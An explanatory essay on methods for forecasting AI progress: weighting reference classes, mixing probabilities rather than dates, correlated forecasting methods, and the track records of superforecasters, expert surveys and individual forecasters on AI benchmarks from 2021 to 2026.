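| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
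| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

He was copying successful forecasters, who usually average over many reference classes instead of picking one. The top three anchors are all broad classes. Humans get much less weight because they are a single example, which may be unusual in ways that don't carry over to AI.

Steinhardt didn't think the exact weights mattered much. He gave current machine learning twice as much weight as thought experiments, but he would have accepted the reverse. He thought many people implicitly weighted one five times as heavily as the other, which he considered indefensible in either direction. If an idea came from one of his three main anchors and he couldn't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gave it at least a 30% chance of eventually getting support from the other two.

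Steven Byrnes objected that he couldn't assign weights without a more specific question, because future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. He thought assigning them might even do harm, much as rating your support for a country from 1 to 10 could make you worse at answering factual questions about it. Steinhardt replied that people disagree strongly about the weights even in the abstract, and that listing them is a quick way to reveal the disagreement.

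Byrnes is right about dated forecasts. Measured trends deserve nearly all the weight on a question about next year's time horizon. The history of electricity deserves much more weight on a question about how soon automated research would raise productivity. Steinhardt also said that the weights he would actually use depend on the question.

### Mix probabilities, not dates

Once a forecaster has chosen weights for a particular question, the combined forecast is a weighted average of probabilities:

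P(by year T) = w₁ × P₁(by year T) + w₂ × P₂(by year T) + …

The weights add up to 1, so someone who trusts measured trends four times as much as the history of technology gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the trends imply a 60% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 and the history implies 10%, the combined chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

Averaging the dates gives a different answer, for example, when each anchor implies a constant chance per year from the start of 2027.

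| Forecast | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Trends alone | Early 2030 | Early 2037 |
| History alone | 2053 | 2114 |
| Mixture, 4 to 1 | End of 2030 | End of 2053 |

The weighted average of the two medians is late 2034, almost four years later than the mixture's median. The slow anchor has only a fifth of the weight, but its date is so distant that it makes the average much later. In the mixture, the slow anchor delays the median by only about a year but the 90% date by about 17 years, which is sensible for someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon but might take decades. Averaging dates is also impossible if an anchor allows for the event never happening, since "never" has no date.

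A median alone can also make a forecast look worse than it was. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median about nine years too late, but they also gave a 26.5% chance to dates before 2030.

The same rule applies to combining people's forecasts. In the expert panel run by Tetlock and Karger, about half of the variance in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A range based only on the typical expert's uncertainty therefore leaves out half the variance and is about 30% too narrow.

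As events unfold, forecasters should multiply each anchor's weight by the probability of what happened under that anchor. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the weights in the example go from 4 : 1 to 4 × 0.4 : 1 × 0.9. The trend anchor's share falls from 80% to 64%, so abandoning trends altogether at that point would be an overreaction.

### Several anchors can amount to one

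Suppose a forecaster weights four anchors equally. Three give a 60% chance by 2030 and one gives 10%, so the average is 47.5%. If the three high figures all come from extending the same growth in computation, the forecaster really has only two anchors, and weighting those equally gives 35%.

Shared assumptions also limit how much accuracy a forecaster gains by averaging. If n methods each have a typical error of s, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of the average is

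s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If three methods are each off by about two years and their errors are unrelated, their average will be off by about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the average will be off by about 1.8 years, and adding more methods of the same kind cannot bring that below 1.7. The AI Futures Project's three dating methods all used the same forecast of effective compute, so their agreement was only modest evidence.

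Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation are not fully independent, because the people who answer surveys and trade on markets read about the models, and everyone saw the same new AI systems. In one tournament, a forecaster also cited the poor results of an earlier contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. That lesson is reasonable, but it makes the second forecast partly dependent on the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats surveys, markets and models as independent, and counts their shared move towards earlier dates as a reason for more confidence.

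### Finding the input that matters most

Bio Anchors went wrong mainly because of one figure, for algorithmic progress, that got far less attention than the brain. A forecaster can look for such figures in advance by moving each input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. Here is the test for the mixture above, with illustrative ranges:

| Input | Range | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
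| Weight on trends | 50% to 90% | 35% to 55% |
| Chance according to trends | 40% to 80% | 34% to 66% |
| Chance according to history | 2% to 30% | 48% to 54% |

Another week of reading about steam engines would barely change this forecast, so the time would be better spent on whether the trend will continue. Changing one input at a time can still understate the uncertainty, because several inputs may be wrong together. The forecast is 21% with all three inputs at their low ends and 75% with all three at their high ends. An input that several anchors share has to change in all of them at once.

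Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to run tests like this on influential AI models, scrutinize them about as closely as climate models, and then compare the predictions with events. This comparison has already begun for people's overall forecasts.

### The mathematics surprises of 2022 and 2025

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

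Google's model set that record on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasters look much better. But they hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so the result still came about three years early. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, expecting a score of 57% when the actual score was about 68%. They overestimated progress on a test of how well an AI resists images altered to fool it.

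The error occurred despite the effort put into forecasting. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 50.3% score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that anyone expected more than 50% by 2025. A different reference class might have helped. One commenter recalled that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

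Steinhardt then made his own predictions for June 2023 by combining the overall trend with a list of specific improvements and the points each might add. The new MATH record, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he admits he forgot that larger models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed did happen. He ranked his forecasts about level with Metaculus's and well ahead of Hypermind's, though this was based on only two questions.

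The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, tried to persuade one another before giving final answers. (Hadshar's rerun of Cotra's model used the superforecasters' answers.) By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. This table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

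| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single result of average strength, they multiply the odds in favour of trusting the experts over the superforecasters by about 3. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then put about three quarters of the weight on the experts for questions about AI benchmarks. If the four results were independent, they would multiply the odds by about 65, and the experts would get 98% of the weight.

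### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023) reports a Brier score of 0.21 for their median answers on narrow tasks. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

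The researchers therefore did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, but their errors didn't lean strongly towards late dates. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had put every milestone closer by the same factor. Levermore thought he had probably undercounted the milestones AI had reached, which would make the researchers' dates look too early when they weren't.

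When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the answers were less impressive because researchers often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). A year after that survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of all occupations had moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so these surveys can show which way opinion is moving but can't provide a reliable date.

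### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would do in 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. As a group they expected fast progress, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
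|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
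| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks and not far off on two more. Their worst miss was revenue, partly because the survey supplied an OpenAI figure from August. The correct starting point, in December, was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, which few people expected.

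Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so this is a test on only seven events, however many people responded.

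### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Cotra finished third in that survey, although she had expected only about $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026 she predicted what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored all ten predictions in mid-August, with help from two AI models.

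| Field | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
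| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

AI progress was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and about on track in logistics. She hesitated over the journal paper only because it wasn't clear whether AI agents could write up their results well enough to publish. She was sure that AI hadn't planned a wedding from start to finish, since she would have heard about it.

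Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace. AI had achieved four by then, counting the two doubtful cases. That fits her impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but one extra success out of ten could easily be chance. The tasks also had to be easy to specify, and those tend to suit AI.

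### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities more often than they have overestimated them, and by larger amounts. They greatly underestimated results on MATH and the Olympiad, but overestimated the result on SWE-bench by seven points. The tendency to underestimate is clearest among superforecasters and weakest among people who already expected fast progress. In the 2025 survey, the benchmark forecasts of people who expected fast progress were about right, and Cotra's that year were mostly too high.

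Forecasts about society have missed in both directions. The 2025 respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Forecasters have also overestimated progress in some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 60 times as much as the machines did.

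Moving every AI date earlier by a fixed amount would therefore be a mistake. A forecaster whose dates for mathematics have been too late three times in a row should move those dates earlier, but should be much less sure about doing the same for forecasts about weddings.

### Trends against arguments from difficulty

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend on each question. The median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the program either. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which gave the program an advantage.

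The written reasons in the 2025 survey support the same conclusion. On Cybench, the benchmark where forecasts were furthest off, many people didn't extrapolate from existing scores. They argued instead that the tasks were hard, or that companies wouldn't want to advertise a model's hacking skills. Only a few dozen respondents gave reasons, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it does show a common weakness, which is to say that a test is hard without estimating how many months the difficulty will add, as a forecast requires.

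Forecasters who extend a trend can still choose the wrong one. In April and May 2026, Tetlock and Karger's panel predicted the longest time horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so their forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is METR's original figure, which was already too slow for recent models. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

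Trends are also of little help when a benchmark is new or a model breaks the pattern. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. In the 2025 survey, people who answered before the announcement underestimated progress on the benchmark, and those who answered afterwards slightly overestimated it.

When a question has no trend to extrapolate, a forecaster has to combine whatever anchors are available. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, did this to estimate the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he starts with a low base rate, since the problems are about a century old on average and mathematicians had solved only one. He then considers AI's progress on mathematics tests,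 and gives most weight to a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. His forecast was 40%, twice the panel's median.

He gave only 2% for 2027, because the question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. That forecast will almost certainly score well, even though AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Forecasters can score well by reading the rules carefully, which is a useful skill but a different one from foreseeing what AI will do.

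### From next year's scores to distant dates

So far there is little evidence that the people who were most accurate about next year are also the ones to trust about 2040. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance.

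One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Erdil differ by many years on when AI will automate most work. Much of that gap comes from how far each trusts a high score as a sign of progress towards that point, and correct benchmark forecasts will not settle this disagreement, however many there are.

Short-range results can still discredit a long-range forecast that depends on them. The same 2026 panel gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The best models had probably reached that by November 2026, more than three years early. This gives panelists a reason to move their automation forecasts earlier if they expected slow automation because time horizons would grow slowly, but not if they expected it because companies adopt technology slowly.

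The panel's median long-range forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. That median applies only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, their forecast implies a 50% chance that it arrives by around 2057.

Questions with deadlines a few years away would test such views better than next year's benchmarks. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. Sarma and colleagues also suggest choosing in advance which observations should overturn a long-range forecast, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating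 more than half of AI research.
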